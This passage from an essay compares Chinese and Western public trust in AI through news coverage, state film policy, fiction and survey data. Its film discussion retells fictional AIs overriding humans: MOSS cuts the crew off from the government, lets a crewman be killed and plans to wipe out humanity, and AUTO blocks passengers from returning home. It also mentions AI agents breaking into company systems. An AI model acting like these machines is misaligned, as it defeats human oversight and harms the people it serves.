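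North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral. The gap fell to 5.0 points once the researchers allowed for negative tone, so general gloom accounts for only part of it. Fiction may explain some of the remaining 5 points, but so may lawsuits, elections and anything else that makes American reporters careful about AI. Politics was the most negative topic in the North American articles, and media, entertainment and law were also among the more negative. Coverage of AI in health care, retail and finance was generally more positive.

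In these results, articles from India and the Middle East were negative about as rarely as articles from China. India has a large private press, so positive coverage of AI does not depend on a government that controls the news. The negative tone of North American coverage may need explaining as much as the positive tone of Chinese coverage.

Journalism also varies within the West. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, and finds that American outlets with different politics emphasise different AI risks. A conservative and a liberal in Ohio have probably seen the same *Terminator* films, so if their fears about AI differ in the way their newspapers do, news explains the difference better than fiction does. However, people also choose newspapers that already agree with them.

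Chinese readers can find news about AI in their own language that is far more critical than *China Daily*'s. Sixth Tone's essay *How Does Chinese Media Write About AI?* describes 23 influential investigations of AI that appeared between 2019 and 2023 on WeChat, the app many people in China use for messages and news. Most were sceptical and some were hostile. Investigative reporters look for problems, so this sample isn't a good guide to the average Chinese news story.

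The best known of these reports, from *People Magazine*, followed delivery riders who risked their lives to meet an app's deadlines, or paid fines if they missed them. Others described factories where software monitored the workers, and dating apps that trained people to click on the "right" profiles. American investigations more often expose discrimination. In 2016, for example, the news organisation ProPublica found that software for predicting crime was biased against Black people. American and European reporters also follow lawsuits and draft regulations closely, whereas Chinese reporters tend to wait until the authorities have decided.

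That last habit could affect trust. Chinese readers who first hear of a problem when the government announces a rule also learn that someone has dealt with it, while Americans who read about five lawsuits and a stalled bill learn that AI is dangerous and that nobody has dealt with it.

There is weaker evidence that news coverage changes opinions than that coverage differs. Van Noort cites a 2021 study by Cui and Wu in which social media and television produced more positive perceptions of AI in China than newspapers did. If news shapes opinion, people who share a culture but follow different media should differ in this way. But television viewers and newspaper readers may also differ in age or education, which could explain the result.

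Audiences can be more cautious about AI than the news coverage they see. The media-monitoring company Carma analysed 12,000 articles from 2025 and surveyed 6,300 people in 19 markets, as Middle East AI News reports in *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. Carma rated 57% of the coverage as positive, and in most markets the media made the public seem more excited about AI than it was. This may be because chief executives were the most visible commentators and the most consistently positive.

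Japan's attitudes are even harder to explain by news coverage. *The Japan Times* was one of the two upbeat papers in De Boer and colleagues' sample, yet only 22% of people in Japan expected AI and robotics to create more job opportunities, about the same as in the United States. The story-based view doesn't easily explain this either, since people in Japan grew up with Astro Boy, a friendly robot.

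### Useful machines and bad bosses

People in China have had many chances to see automation at work. Everyday uses, such as paying for groceries by phone, give them more reason to trust the technology than factory robots do, because those robots are out of public view. Companies in China also use automation widely. Domino Theory reports that in 2023 the country had 470 robots for every 10,000 employees. A CGTN video that van Noort describes cited an American think tank's estimate that 32% of Chinese businesses used AI, against 22% in the United States and 18% in the European Union.

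Hua Li told Domino Theory that in technology centres such as Hangzhou, where robots increasingly appear in public, people assume that robots will play a larger part in their lives. But people can expect this whether or not they like it; a taxi driver, for example, may be sure that self-driving cars are coming and hate the idea.

Everyday use can also lower trust. The delivery riders in *People Magazine* used AI all day. Sixth Tone mentions reports on young people who were "fighting against algorithms" by clearing cookies, refusing to log in or lingering on posts that bored them to confuse the recommendations. These people disliked what the product did to them when they used it, and were not afraid of a robot revolt. After the riders' story spread, two large companies promised to improve working conditions, and media pressure has since helped to curb facial recognition at hotel check-ins.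 Remedies like these might restore some trust, in which case the news would partly shape people's everyday experience of AI.

Edelman's *Familiarity Breeds Trust in AI* presents everyday benefit as a source of trust, but people who already trust a tool are also more willing to try it. An older survey that De Boer and colleagues cite suggests that familiarity can instead increase worry. Japanese respondents worried more about the effect of robots on society than Dutch or Chinese respondents did, and the researchers suggested that they had learned from long exposure what robots could not do. Following the same people for several years, before and after AI becomes useful to them, would show whether benefit comes before trust.

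### How officials shape fiction

If fiction follows institutions, institutions should have ways to influence it, and in China several are written into law or policy. According to Domino Theory, literature needs government approval before publication, and films need it more than once. *Film Industry Promotion Law*, a guide to the film law that China adopted in 2016, explains that producers must submit an outline of the script in advance, or the whole script if the subject is sensitive. Films must promote "core socialist values". According to the text of the law at China Justice Observer (2016), producers must send the finished film to the national or provincial film department, and nobody may distribute or show it without a release permit.

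Officials have changed their minds about science fiction more than once. *Little Smarty* came out in 1978 with their approval. KrASIA reports in *China’s authorities have new ideas for science fiction films with Chinese characteristics* that they banned the genre a few years later for "polluting people's minds". Ferrario, in *Beijing's new passion for science fiction*, writes that the ban kept science fiction off screens and out of bookshops until the late 1980s. The ban cannot have been complete, because *Dislocation*, the comedy about a robot that goes to meetings, came out in the same decade.

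*The Wandering Earth*, a 2019 film about moving the planet away from a dying sun, cost about $50 million to make and earned nearly $700 million. The next year the China Film Administration and the China Association for Science and Technology published ten measures to help Chinese filmmakers produce more science fiction. The film critic Zhang Wei quotes the policy at length and attributes it to these two bodies in *国家助力发展的十条政策来了*, an October 2020 commentary for the newspaper *Guangming Daily*. RADII's *Chinese Film Authorities Put Sci-Fi at Heart of “Movie Superpower” Plan* also names them and gives the date as 7 August. It adds that the Film Administration is part of the Central Publicity Department, which runs the Communist Party's propaganda. Ferrario mistakenly names the China Academy of Space Technology as the Film Administration's partner, probably because the academy and the association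 share the abbreviation CAST.

The measures covered scripts, special effects, distribution, training and finance. Filmmakers were to have access to a pool of scientific advisers, and schools were to hear about suitable films. Zhang quotes instructions to keep to the "correct direction" and display Chinese values. He connects the policy to China's technological rivalry with the United States and hopes that films will inspire inventors, as *Star Trek* inspired a pioneer of the mobile phone. He also thinks that phone payments, online shopping and shared bicycles have given screenwriters a good setting for science fiction. This is an example of the institutional view that people get used to technology and stories about it follow.

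Officials have continued to back science fiction. Beijing's city government circulated a draft plan, *北京市促进科幻产业发展行动计划*, to develop the science fiction industry between 2024 and 2027, partly to improve the public's scientific literacy. In March 2026 the city and the China Association for Science and Technology hosted a national science fiction convention. Wang (2026), who heads the China Science Writers Association, wrote for the occasion in *中国科幻产业处于“由好转强”的关键跃升期* that science fiction had moved from a fringe subculture into the mainstream.

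The government can also influence writers without instructing them. Hua Li thinks that showcases such as the robot dance at the 2025 gala encourage Chinese writers to focus on positive stories about robots, to keep their work in line with government policy. This is an expert's impression, and counting the friendly and hostile robots in stories from before and after the gala could test it. Virginia Conn sees corporate influence as well. Her example is *AI 2041*, a collection about near-future technology by the novelist Chen Qiufan and the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who has money in some of the technologies it describes. Conn argues that even critical Chinese science fiction, of which there is plenty, makes new technology seem normal and inevitable. If she is right, a story about a treacherous robot might make readers almost as accepting of robots as a story about a faithful one would, and the contrast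 between the loyal companion and rebel frames would matter less than most people assume.

Officials have limited influence, and in promoting science fiction film they were following the audience. *The Wandering Earth* was a commercial success before the 2020 policy, and Ohio State University's *Genre and Chinese Geopolitics* points out that nobody in the party ordered it, although state media later promoted it as a film with Chinese values. By Zhang's count, producers had already registered about 280 science fiction projects in 2019. The policy also came two years after the survey in which most people in China expected AI to create jobs, so it cannot have caused that optimism.

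As Zhang describes it, the policy promotes science and the nation but doesn't require robots to be friendly. In *The Wandering Earth*, a space station's computer similar to HAL tries to stop an astronaut from helping to save the Earth, and he sets fire to it with a bottle of vodka. Hua Li describes a story called "I Decided to Divorce My Robot Wife", in which a man leaves his artificial wife because she is too perfect and too obedient. A film-industry insider who spoke to KrASIA was worried instead that the most famous science fiction films often feature "evil corporations and failing governments". Chinese censors probably have more reason to object to villainous officials than to hostile machines.

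Some officials dislike gloom in general. A newspaper run by the science ministry complained that foreign science fiction films had gone in the wrong direction for years because of their "pessimistic" views of the future. Censorship and import quotas keep many foreign films out of Chinese cinemas, so the state influences which robots people see there, both Western and Chinese.

### Whether the messages need a receptive culture

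One objection is that government promotion works only if people are already receptive to it. De Boer and colleagues describe Confucianism as group-oriented and inclined to follow government policy. They argue that if an East Asian government expects economic benefits from robots, society will readily accept robots too, whereas Westerners are more individualistic and make up their own minds. In that case, culture would be the underlying cause, and official promotion only the means by which it takes effect.

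Even if this is true, it gives little support to the story-based view. A habit of following the government differs from a fondness for faithful machines, because people with that habit would turn against AI if officials told them to, even if they had read *Little Smarty* many times.

The history of science fiction in China is also hard to explain by a steady cultural preference. Official treatment of the genre changed between 1978 and 1983, although Confucianism and Daoism did not. Zhang, writing in a party newspaper, blames "feudal culture" and a lack of scientific spirit for the poor state of Chinese science fiction, and describes the old culture as an obstacle that the state had to overcome.

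Japan again fits this view poorly. De Boer and colleagues count it among the Confucian societies that go along with government policy, and its government has spent heavily on care robots. Yet the Japanese were about as doubtful as Americans that AI would bring jobs. De Boer and colleagues reply that people in Japan may follow the policy while privately feeling left out of it. That would explain why people comply, but surveys of trust measure how they privately feel.

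Chinese audiences are not especially docile either. On social media, science fiction fans mocked the 2020 measures as a call for "positive energy", the stock phrase for behaviour the party approves of. Ferrario describes neo-Maoists who attack the state-backed novelist Liu Cixin as a bourgeois reactionary. Van Noort thinks the Chinese state has complete control over the emotions its media project, but cannot control how people receive them.

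A more modest version of the objection still holds. People whose parents had no refrigerator can more easily believe that technology will make their country rich. Selina Xu's emphasis on memories of poverty fits this, and so does the rarity of negative AI coverage in India. But those memories come from recent economic history, and people anywhere could acquire them. Taiwan would make a good test, because its people share much of the mainland's language, philosophy and religion but have a different government, press and economic history. If old culture is the main influence on attitudes to AI, Taiwanese attitudes should resemble those on the mainland.

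## The view that the contrast between China and the West is overdrawn

The story-based view holds only if Chinese and Western fiction portray machines very differently. Supporters of the institutional view mostly don't challenge that assumption, but other critics reject it. They point out that Chinese novelists learned science fiction largely from Western books, that one of China's biggest hit films features a computer that abandons the Earth, and that American children grow up with stories about faithful robots.

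The more the two countries' stories overlap, the stronger their effect on each person has to be to explain the gap in the polls. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of Americans and 40% of people in China grew up mainly on stories of rebellious machines, and that such stories make a person 20 percentage points less likely to trust AI. Fiction would then account for 6 points (30% of 20) of the 55-point gap that Edelman found. Even if every American and nobody in China had grown up on these stories, fiction would account for only 20 points.

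### Chinese novelists on "Chineseness"

At the 2020 seminar on AI in Chinese science fiction, which the Berggruen Institute ran with Cave and Dihal's centre in Cambridge, novelists were asked what distinguishes Chinese science fiction written since the late 1970s from its Western counterparts. Xia Jia replied that there is no essential "Chineseness" and attributed the differences to China's particular experience of modernisation, including the active part that poor and marginalised people played in its revolution. On her account, Chinese writers draw on a different history but have not inherited a special attitude to machines.

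Chen Qiufan said that the conventions and tastes of science fiction come largely from the West, and that a whole generation of Chinese authors began by imitating Western ones. He finds adding Chinese expressions or symbols to such stories laboured and superficial. He hopes for fiction about a truly Chinese order of science and technology, but thinks writers and scholars have only begun to discuss what that would be.

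Baoshu saw more of a difference. He said that Chinese writers have deliberately combined science fiction with local traditions, and that their work often touches on family lineage, filial piety (the duty of children to their parents) and the heavenly Tao. These themes can change a fictional robot's role. For example, a writer interested in filial piety may well have the robot care for a grandfather. But the themes don't determine whether the robot stays loyal, and Baoshu himself said that an AI far beyond the human mind can feel dreadful.

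Another speaker, the researcher Sanfeng, stressed the influence of *Black Mirror*, a British television series in which new technology usually makes people's lives worse. His examples included stories by Xia Jia, Baoshu, Chen and Hao Jingfang, four of the five novelists at the seminar. For a hopeful book about humans and AI living together, he chose a Japanese one, Hiroshi Yamamoto's *The Stories of Ibis*, which would be slightly surprising if Chinese fiction were full of friendly AI.

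These are literary writers, though, and novelists anywhere may dislike a label that makes them spokespeople for their nation. Most people in China have probably never read their stories about AI, and films reach far more people.

### MOSS

MOSS is the computer in *The Wandering Earth* (2019) and its prequel, *The Wandering Earth II* (2023), which each earned roughly 97% or more of their takings in China. The first film took about $645 million there and only $7 million elsewhere, according to The Numbers' *China Box Office for The Wandering Earth (流浪地球) (2019)*, although other estimates of the total are nearer $700 million. Estimates for the second range from $517 million in The Numbers' *The Wandering Earth 2 (流浪地球2) (2023)* to $600 million in Golden Globes' *China Box Office March 26, 2023* (2023). Only about $14.5 million of that came from abroad, according to Liao's *Sci-Fi Movie Wandering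 Earth II Makes Over USD14.5 Million Overseas* (2023). The second film's makers aimed it mainly at Chinese audiences, according to LSE's *What can a science fiction blockbuster teach us about China's worldview* (2024).

In the first film, humanity has fitted the Earth with ten thousand engines to push it away from a dying sun, and MOSS commands the space station that accompanies it. When Jupiter's gravity pulls the planet off course, MOSS calculates that the Earth is lost. *Governing Survival, Managing Excess* (Zhuoyi Wang, 2026) describes how MOSS then declares the project a failure and starts the Helios plan, an evacuation protocol under which the station will leave with embryos, seeds, DNA maps and digital archives to restart civilisation elsewhere.

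Liu Peiqiang, an astronaut whose son is on Earth, wants to attempt a last rescue. MOSS cuts the station's link to the world government so that he cannot ask for permission, and the station's automatic defences kill his Russian colleague. Liu sets fire to MOSS, regains contact and wins the government's approval. He then dies flying the station into a jet of plasma, which sets off the explosion that pushes the Earth to safety.

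MOSS can be called loyal because it is following a plan made for exactly this emergency. Sino-Cinema's *The Wandering Earth (2019)* describes it as programmed to stop the astronauts. The plan would preserve the human species, which was the purpose of the whole project, but it would leave everyone on the planet to die. MOSS overrides both the crew and the government to carry it out, betraying almost every living person.

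HAL 9000 also kills astronauts to protect a mission. The reviewers Sorg and Pearce (2019), in *Not All Who Wander*, thought MOSS sounded like HAL, the ship's robot in *WALL-E*, and GERTY, the computer in the British film *Moon* that ends up helping the astronaut in its care. American films have long influenced the director, Frant Gwo, and *Terminator 2* made him want to direct science fiction.

In the prequel, MOSS is still a quantum computer called 550W that interviews would-be astronauts. Liu wants the job because it will get his family into an underground city, where there is room for only half of humanity. 550W tells him that his "optimal choice" is to abandon his dying wife and make her father their son's guardian. Liu tries to throw a chair, but it is bolted to the floor. His wife later gives him much the same advice, saying a place underground would be "wasted" on her. The computer's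 reasoning is cruel, but it is close to that of the people who ration the shelters.

In a scene during the credits, MOSS reveals that it helped cause the film's disasters and intends to annihilate humanity. That goes further than anything HAL attempts. Even so, *The Ignition of Species Being*, a Marxist essay on the prequel, calls MOSS a benefactor that takes over work people would otherwise have to do together. Zhuoyi Wang also sees hints that MOSS quietly lets an engineer run a forbidden experiment because it will solve a problem the authorities cannot.

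Critics disagree just as much about the first film. In *The Wandering Earth*, a collection of scholars' essays, Liu and Rofel (2020) describe a rogue AI with a secret agenda. RogerEbert.com's review praises the script for not making a scapegoat of anyone, including MOSS, and the Canadian novelist Peter Watts found no villains in the film. At the Berggruen seminar, the novelist Fei Dao compared humans and AI to parents and children, since an AI learns from the data people give it. He asked what would happen if people taught it to behave like MOSS.

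The *Wandering Earth* films differ from Hollywood's more in how people behave than in how the computer behaves. SFRA Review's *Review of The Wandering Earth II* (2024) traces both films largely to American disaster films, especially Roland Emmerich's. Watts (2019), in *The Oxymoronic Earth*, called the first film one of the most derivative he had ever seen, but also unlike anything he had seen, because the whole human race pulls together without complaint. Zhuoyi Wang similarly finds that institutions and coordination avert disaster where Hollywood would rely on an exceptional family or a lone hero. The films could therefore increase viewers' faith in collective effort without increasing their faith in computers.

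Trust in AI was still very high in China in 2025, two years after the second of these two films came out. This suggests that stories about treacherous machines don't make people much warier of AI. But without surveys of the same people before and after they saw the film, nobody can tell whether trust would otherwise have been higher.

### Unease without revolt

By about 1980, Chinese writers had begun to portray robots as more than obedient servants. In a talk summarised by the Berggruen Institute, the scholar Wu Yan said that Xiao Jianheng explored how robots might learn and become aware of their situation, while Wei Yahua considered how society might have to rebuild its morals. Readers started to ask what moral code a machine should follow. Later generations worried that an AI might disguise its intentions or rebel. Since 1984, Wu said, Chinese fiction about AI has often described competition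 between humans and the species that come after them.

Some of the most unsettling machines in Chinese fiction are perfectly obedient. One is the too-perfect wife in "I Decided to Divorce My Robot Wife", set in a future China where parents have favoured sons for so long that there are too few women and men have to marry robots. Hua Li, speaking to Domino Theory, read the story as an attack on the preference for sons and on the traditional idea of a good wife, but also saw unease about giving machines a place in the family.

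Tang Fei's story about the household AI that only the husband can configure is unsettling for a different reason, because the wife gains no power in the marriage. Li told Domino Theory that the story also touches on a fear that women will lose a role some of them want. She said many Chinese women believe marrying well is better than working well, and a machine that runs the home makes relying on marriage riskier.

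These stories are good evidence that Chinese fiction is not always optimistic about AI. They are weaker evidence that it resembles *The Terminator*, because neither the robot wife nor the household AI turns on its owner. The influence of *Black Mirror* is also weak evidence of a resemblance, since many of its episodes are about people misusing technology that works as intended. Of the Chinese machines described here, only MOSS is an obvious rebel.

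### Faithful machines in Western films

Western audiences have loved many loyal robots. R2-D2, the small droid in *Star Wars* (1977), carries a princess's plea for help across a desert and sticks by its friends in film after film. Baymax, the inflatable nurse in Disney's *Big Hero 6* (2014), looks after a boy whose brother has died. In *The Wild Robot* (2024), a household robot called Roz washes up on an island and raises an orphaned gosling.

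Baymax and Roz are loyal without always being obedient. The boy once removes Baymax's medical programming so that it will take revenge for him, but when he tries again, Baymax refuses to let him. Roz resists when her manufacturer sends other robots to bring her back. The company might reasonably call her a rebel, but few viewers will side with the company.

*WALL-E* (2008) has a loyal robot and a dangerous one. WALL-E, a small rubbish compactor left behind on a ruined Earth, helps bring humanity home. AUTO, the autopilot of the ship where people now live, tries to stop them. *Human crisis*, an essay on an Emory University site, explains that the head of a large company had told AUTO to prevent any return until Earth could sustain life. AUTO keeps following this order after the passengers' interests have changed, much as MOSS does.

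*The Wandering Earth II* also pairs its alarming computer with a lovable robot. Haixia Dushi Bao's *《流浪地球2》中的“硬科技”* (2023), a Chinese newspaper article on the film's technology, singles out the charming robot dog Benben. Cinema audiences in Shanghai and Chicago could both have loved a clumsy little robot and disliked a computer that put its instructions ahead of people.

Even the Terminator films include a loyal machine. In the first film, a Terminator tries to kill a woman, but in the 1991 sequel, another of the same model protects her son and asks to be destroyed so that nobody can use its parts to build Skynet. The claim that Americans grew up with the Terminator is therefore ambiguous, because it could refer to either machine.

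Many of these friendly robots come from family films, while the murderous ones appear mostly in films for teenagers and adults. Americans may learn to love robots as children and fear them later. If cultivation theory is right, both kinds of film should shape attitudes toward robots, and family films have very large audiences.

### The contrast as a stereotype

Some critics think the contrast reveals more about the West than about China. Rees suggests that what people from different cultures assume about each other may partly explain it. When she lists the supposed differences between East and West over robots, she adds that Westerners, at least, believe in them.

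Westerners have associated machines with the East for centuries. Rees describes the water clock with moving knights that the caliph of Baghdad sent to Charlemagne around 807, and a mechanical angel that the traveller William of Rubruck saw in the Mongol capital. She thinks a significant part of the West's unease about robots comes from this association. She also links Western workers' fear that automation will turn them into cogs to an old Western picture of the East as a place where central planners crush the individual.

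Scholars use the term "techno-orientalism" for the habit of imagining Asia as a place of advanced machines and machine-like people. In their view, the claim that Chinese people welcome robots can sound like a compliment while implying that they are docile. The habit also encourages writers to choose examples that fit the stereotype. There is a sharp contrast between *The Terminator* and Astro Boy, for example, but hardly any between *WALL-E* and *The Wandering Earth*.

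Astro Boy is Japanese, and in the 2018 index people in Japan shared Americans' doubts about AI and jobs. A writer who treats "the East" as one culture will miss this. Rees points out that a Japanese roboticist, Masahiro Mori, identified the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel when an object looks almost human.

Yet Rees also makes sweeping contrasts. She describes China, Japan and South Korea together as far more welcoming to machine intelligence, and attributes part of the difference to religion. A stereotype can also be partly true even if people repeat it for bad reasons, and the polling gap comes from what people in China and the United States told interviewers.

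### What a fair count would need

Defenders of the contrast can accept all these examples. Suppose China and the United States had each made 100 films about AI, and machines rebelled in 20 of the Chinese films and 60 of the American ones. A critic could still list 20 Chinese films with rebels and 40 American films without them, even though rebels would be three times as common in the American films. Virginia Conn may therefore be right in her impression, in Domino Theory, that robot uprisings are rarer in Chinese fiction. The novelists' remarks at the seminar don't contradict her, since writers who imitate a foreign genre can leave parts of it out. She knows the field well, but she gave no figures.

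A fair count of loyal and rebellious machines would start with box-office charts, bestseller lists and streaming rankings from each country, because critics' lists of famous robots favour the memorable ones. It would cover several decades of films, television, games, online novels and children's books. If Wu is right that worries about rebellion came late to Chinese fiction, younger people in China grew up with more stories about rebellious machines than older people did, and the view that stories shape attitudes would predict that the younger group is warier of AI.

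Foreign works show why audience size matters. *M3GAN*, an American film about a robot doll that kills to protect a girl, opened in China in March 2023, when Hollywood releases were doing badly there, according to Golden Globes. In a simple list of titles, it would count the same as *The Wandering Earth II*, which was still in cinemas and had taken hundreds of millions of dollars.

Researchers would then need rules for classifying machines. They should code each machine separately, because *WALL-E* has both loyal and rebellious ones. For each machine they could record whom or what it serves, whose orders it refuses, whom it harms and whether the story presents it as right. MOSS would then count as both loyal to a mission and harmful to people. Coders from both countries should work independently, without knowing what result the researchers expect. They should also report how often they agreed,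 because critics have described MOSS so differently.

The nearest thing to such a count is a study by Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues, which Wright (2022) summarises in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*. It sorts fictional AIs into four types:

- Machine-type AIs are automated, have little consciousness and generally do not learn.
- Human-type AIs, the most common, look and talk like people and have independent roles in society.
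- Buddy-type AIs help with human tasks or extend human thinking, and usually have no body.
- Infrastructure-type AIs are highly connected and do jobs such as managing a facility.

These types do not separate loyal machines from rebellious ones. MOSS and AUTO would probably both count as infrastructure, along with a harmless program that controls an office's heating. The "Buddy" type includes automated weapons, although its name suggests a loyal companion. Wright's summary also includes no comparison between China and the West.

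No published study seems to have counted loyal and rebellious machines in both Chinese and Western fiction, let alone adjusted the counts for audience size. Such a study would be large but manageable, because researchers could apply Piper and Pearman's method for news articles to a few thousand Chinese and English plot summaries.

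## How large the difference in trust and fear is

All three views are attempts to explain a gap in trust that Edelman put at 55 percentage points. Other surveys have found a smaller gap, and people in China and the United States are much closer in how risky they think AI is.

### What Edelman asked

In an online poll from 17 to 27 October 2025, Edelman asked, "How much do you trust the below technology?" In China, 87% of respondents trusted AI, compared with 67% in Brazil, 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States.

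In a separate question, Edelman asked people whether they felt resistant, hesitant, comfortable, enthusiastic or passionate about the growing use of AI. It counted the last two answers as embracing AI and the first two as rejecting it. By that measure, 54% of people in China embraced AI and 10% rejected it, compared with 17% and 49% in the United States. "Reject" is too strong for some of these people. A nurse who feels hesitant about a new diagnostic program, and wants to see it tested first, would count as rejecting AI.

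Edelman's figures for China also vary. Trust there was 78% in November 2023, and Axios' *Trust in AI is much higher in China than in the U.S.* reports another Edelman survey that found 72%. The American figure stayed between 30% and 32%, so the gap was 48 points in one survey, 40 in another and 55 in the latest. Either the samples differ from one survey to the next, or Chinese opinion can change substantially within two years, which is hard to explain by stories people heard as children.

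In China, 88% of respondents aged 18 to 34 trusted AI, compared with 86% of those aged 55 and over, so the results also don't show the wariness among younger people that the story-based view predicts. In the United States, trust was 40% in the younger group and 23% in the older one.

### Smaller gaps in other surveys

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, is the broadest survey, covering 48,340 people in 47 countries. Each person read a description of one kind of AI, chosen at random from generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI for hiring and promotion, and AI in general, and then said how willing they were to trust it. In China 68% were at least somewhat willing, compared with 41% in the United States. This 27-point gap is half the size of Edelman's.

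The scoring cannot explain the difference, because both surveys counted every answer above the midpoint of the scale. Differences between the questions probably matter more. A person may trust AI the way she trusts aviation, but still hesitate when a researcher describes a program that helps decide whether she gets a job.

Gillespie and colleagues asked about feelings separately. More than 80% of people in China felt at least moderately optimistic and excited, and 43% felt at least moderately worried. On a scale from 1 to 5, worry averaged 2.4 in China and 3.0 in the United States. In late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, it averaged 2.6 in both countries. Americans were already less willing to rely on AI then, so the difference in trust came before the difference in worry. Chatbots and the news about them were new in the period from 2022 to 2024, while the classic robot films had not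 changed.

Perceived risk differs even less, at 3.1 out of 5 in China and 3.4 in the United States. It also predicts trust poorly. Japan had the same risk score as China but trusted AI less than the United States did. India had the same risk score as the United States but trusted AI more than China did. The University of Melbourne and KPMG's summary of the Chinese results, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), reports that 67% of respondents were concerned about negative outcomes and 51% had experienced or seen one, but only 10% thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

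The polling company Ipsos asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI make them excited and, separately, nervous. Ipsos (2026) found that 83% of people in China were excited, compared with 36% in Australia, where 67% were nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, shows that fewer than half of people in China were nervous in Ipsos's 2025 survey. The report describes North American and European countries as generally less excited and more nervous.

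Ipsos also found that 79% of people in China said they do not always trust AI tools but use them anyway, the highest share among the Asia-Pacific economies it compared. This figure and Edelman's 87% can both be true, because people can trust AI in general and still check the train times a chatbot gives them. Wider use of AI also raises the Ipsos figure, since people who never use AI cannot say they use it anyway.

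Chinese and American views on losing jobs to AI hardly differ. S&P Global (2026) reports that about half of adult internet users in both countries agree that AI might replace their jobs.

Pew Research Center, unlike Ipsos, asks people to weigh their concern about AI against their excitement. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports whether people in 25 countries were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, more excited than concerned, or equally both. China was not one of the 25. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with only 29% of Germans, so attitudes differ within the West.

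| Survey | Sample | Question | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman, October 2025 | Online, about 1,000 people per country | How much they trust AI (top four of nine points) | China 87%, Brazil 67%, Germany 39%, Britain 36%, US 32% |
| Edelman, October 2025 | Same | Feelings about the growing use of AI ("enthusiastic" or "passionate") | China 54%, Brazil 35%, Britain 18%, US 17%, Germany 16% |
| Gillespie and colleagues, November 2024 to January 2025 | Online, 1,001 to 1,098 people per country | How willing they are to trust AI (top three of seven points) | China 68%, Brazil 55%, Britain 42%, US 41%, Germany 32% |
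| Gillespie and colleagues, November 2024 to January 2025 | Same | How worried they feel (average, from 1 to 5) | Brazil 3.2, Germany 3.2, US 3.0, Britain 2.9, China 2.4 |
| Ipsos, 2026 | Adults in each country | Whether AI products and services make them excited | China 83%, Thailand 77%, Indonesia 76%, Australia 36% |
| Poushter and colleagues, January to June 2025 | National samples, by phone, face to face or from panels recruited at random | Whether they are more concerned than excited | US 50%, Brazil 48%, Britain 39%, Indonesia 32%, Germany 29% |

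The evidence on American attitudes is stronger than the evidence on Chinese attitudes. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys with different wording, all of which found more negative views than positive ones. The evidence on China comes from fewer surveys, and the two that measured trust directly were both conducted online.

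American opinion of AI may also be getting worse. The consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a report published in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, net sentiment in the United States had fallen from strongly positive to barely positive in two years, while Asian and emerging markets stayed far more optimistic. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* notes that the poll did not cover China, so it cannot show whether the gap between the two countries has grown.

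No published survey seems to have compared the two countries since AI agents broke into several companies' computer systems in the summer of 2026. Pew's latest international survey covered 37 countries, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a mixture of concern and excitement. But Pew had finished its interviews by June, according to *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026).

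### How much of the gap could be survey error

Online surveys exclude few people in either country for lack of internet access, since Edelman puts internet use at 92% in China and 93% in the United States. A bigger problem is that people who join survey panels are unusual. In Gillespie and colleagues' Chinese sample, 76% had a university degree, compared with 56% in the American one. People over 65 made up 10% of the Chinese sample when they should have made up 17%, and city dwellers were over-represented.

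Gillespie and colleagues found that the differences between countries remained after they allowed for age and education. The gap could still be smaller than it looks. If graduates in China are 20 points more willing to trust AI than other people there, and only a fifth of Chinese adults have degrees, the Chinese figure would drop from 68% to about 57%, and the gap with the United States from 27 points to 16. The 20-point difference is a guess and is probably too high.

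Edelman's results by income suggest that a more representative sample would not remove the gap. Among the poorest quarter of its Chinese respondents, 36% thought generative AI would leave people like them behind, compared with 47% among the richest quarter of its American respondents. But the poorest people on an online panel are not the poorest in the country, and both polls miss people who have never filled in a web survey, such as some elderly farmers.

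There are signs in Edelman's Chinese data that some respondents tend to agree with any statement or give everything a high score. Among Chinese respondents who trusted AI, 85% agreed that generative AI was being forced on them whether they wanted it or not, compared with 48% of Americans who trusted AI. Edelman also asked which people could be trusted to tell the truth about generative AI. In China every group scored between 80% and 88%, including chief executives and online influencers, so a score of 87% for AI itself does not stand out. In the United States the same groups scored between 27% and 71%.

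One rough correction uses trust in friends and family. The share of respondents who trusted them to tell the truth about AI was 17 points higher in China than in the United States. Chinese friends and relatives are unlikely to be that much more truthful, so most of the difference may come from how people use the scale. Subtracting all 17 points from Edelman's 55-point gap leaves 38 points.

The other correction uses questions that people cannot answer by simply agreeing. In seven questions, Edelman made people choose between two opposite predictions, such as whether AI will improve most people's work lives or make them worse. Chinese respondents were more optimistic every time, by 26 to 40 points, with an average of 33. These questions measure expectations about AI, not trust, but it is reassuring that the gap is in the thirties with both methods. People in China also did not agree with everything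 Ipsos asked, since most said AI excited them but fewer than half said it made them nervous.

A third possible source of error is caution. Respondents in China who doubt that a survey is anonymous may prefer not to criticise a technology that the government promotes. Edelman did not ask its Chinese respondents about their politics, or whether they trusted government leaders and regulators to tell the truth about AI, presumably because such questions are sensitive. In the same poll, 39% of Chinese respondents did say that business leaders would not be honest about job cuts, but criticising business leaders is safer than criticising a national project.

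None of these surveys measured caution, although a standard method exists. Researchers show half the sample three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus "I trust AI". People report only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals an opinion about AI. If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 2.1, about 60% of people agree with the extra statement. Until someone tries this in China, the effect of caution there is a guess. If one in ten of the Chinese respondents who told Edelman they trusted AI did not mean it, the figure would fall from 87% to 78%.

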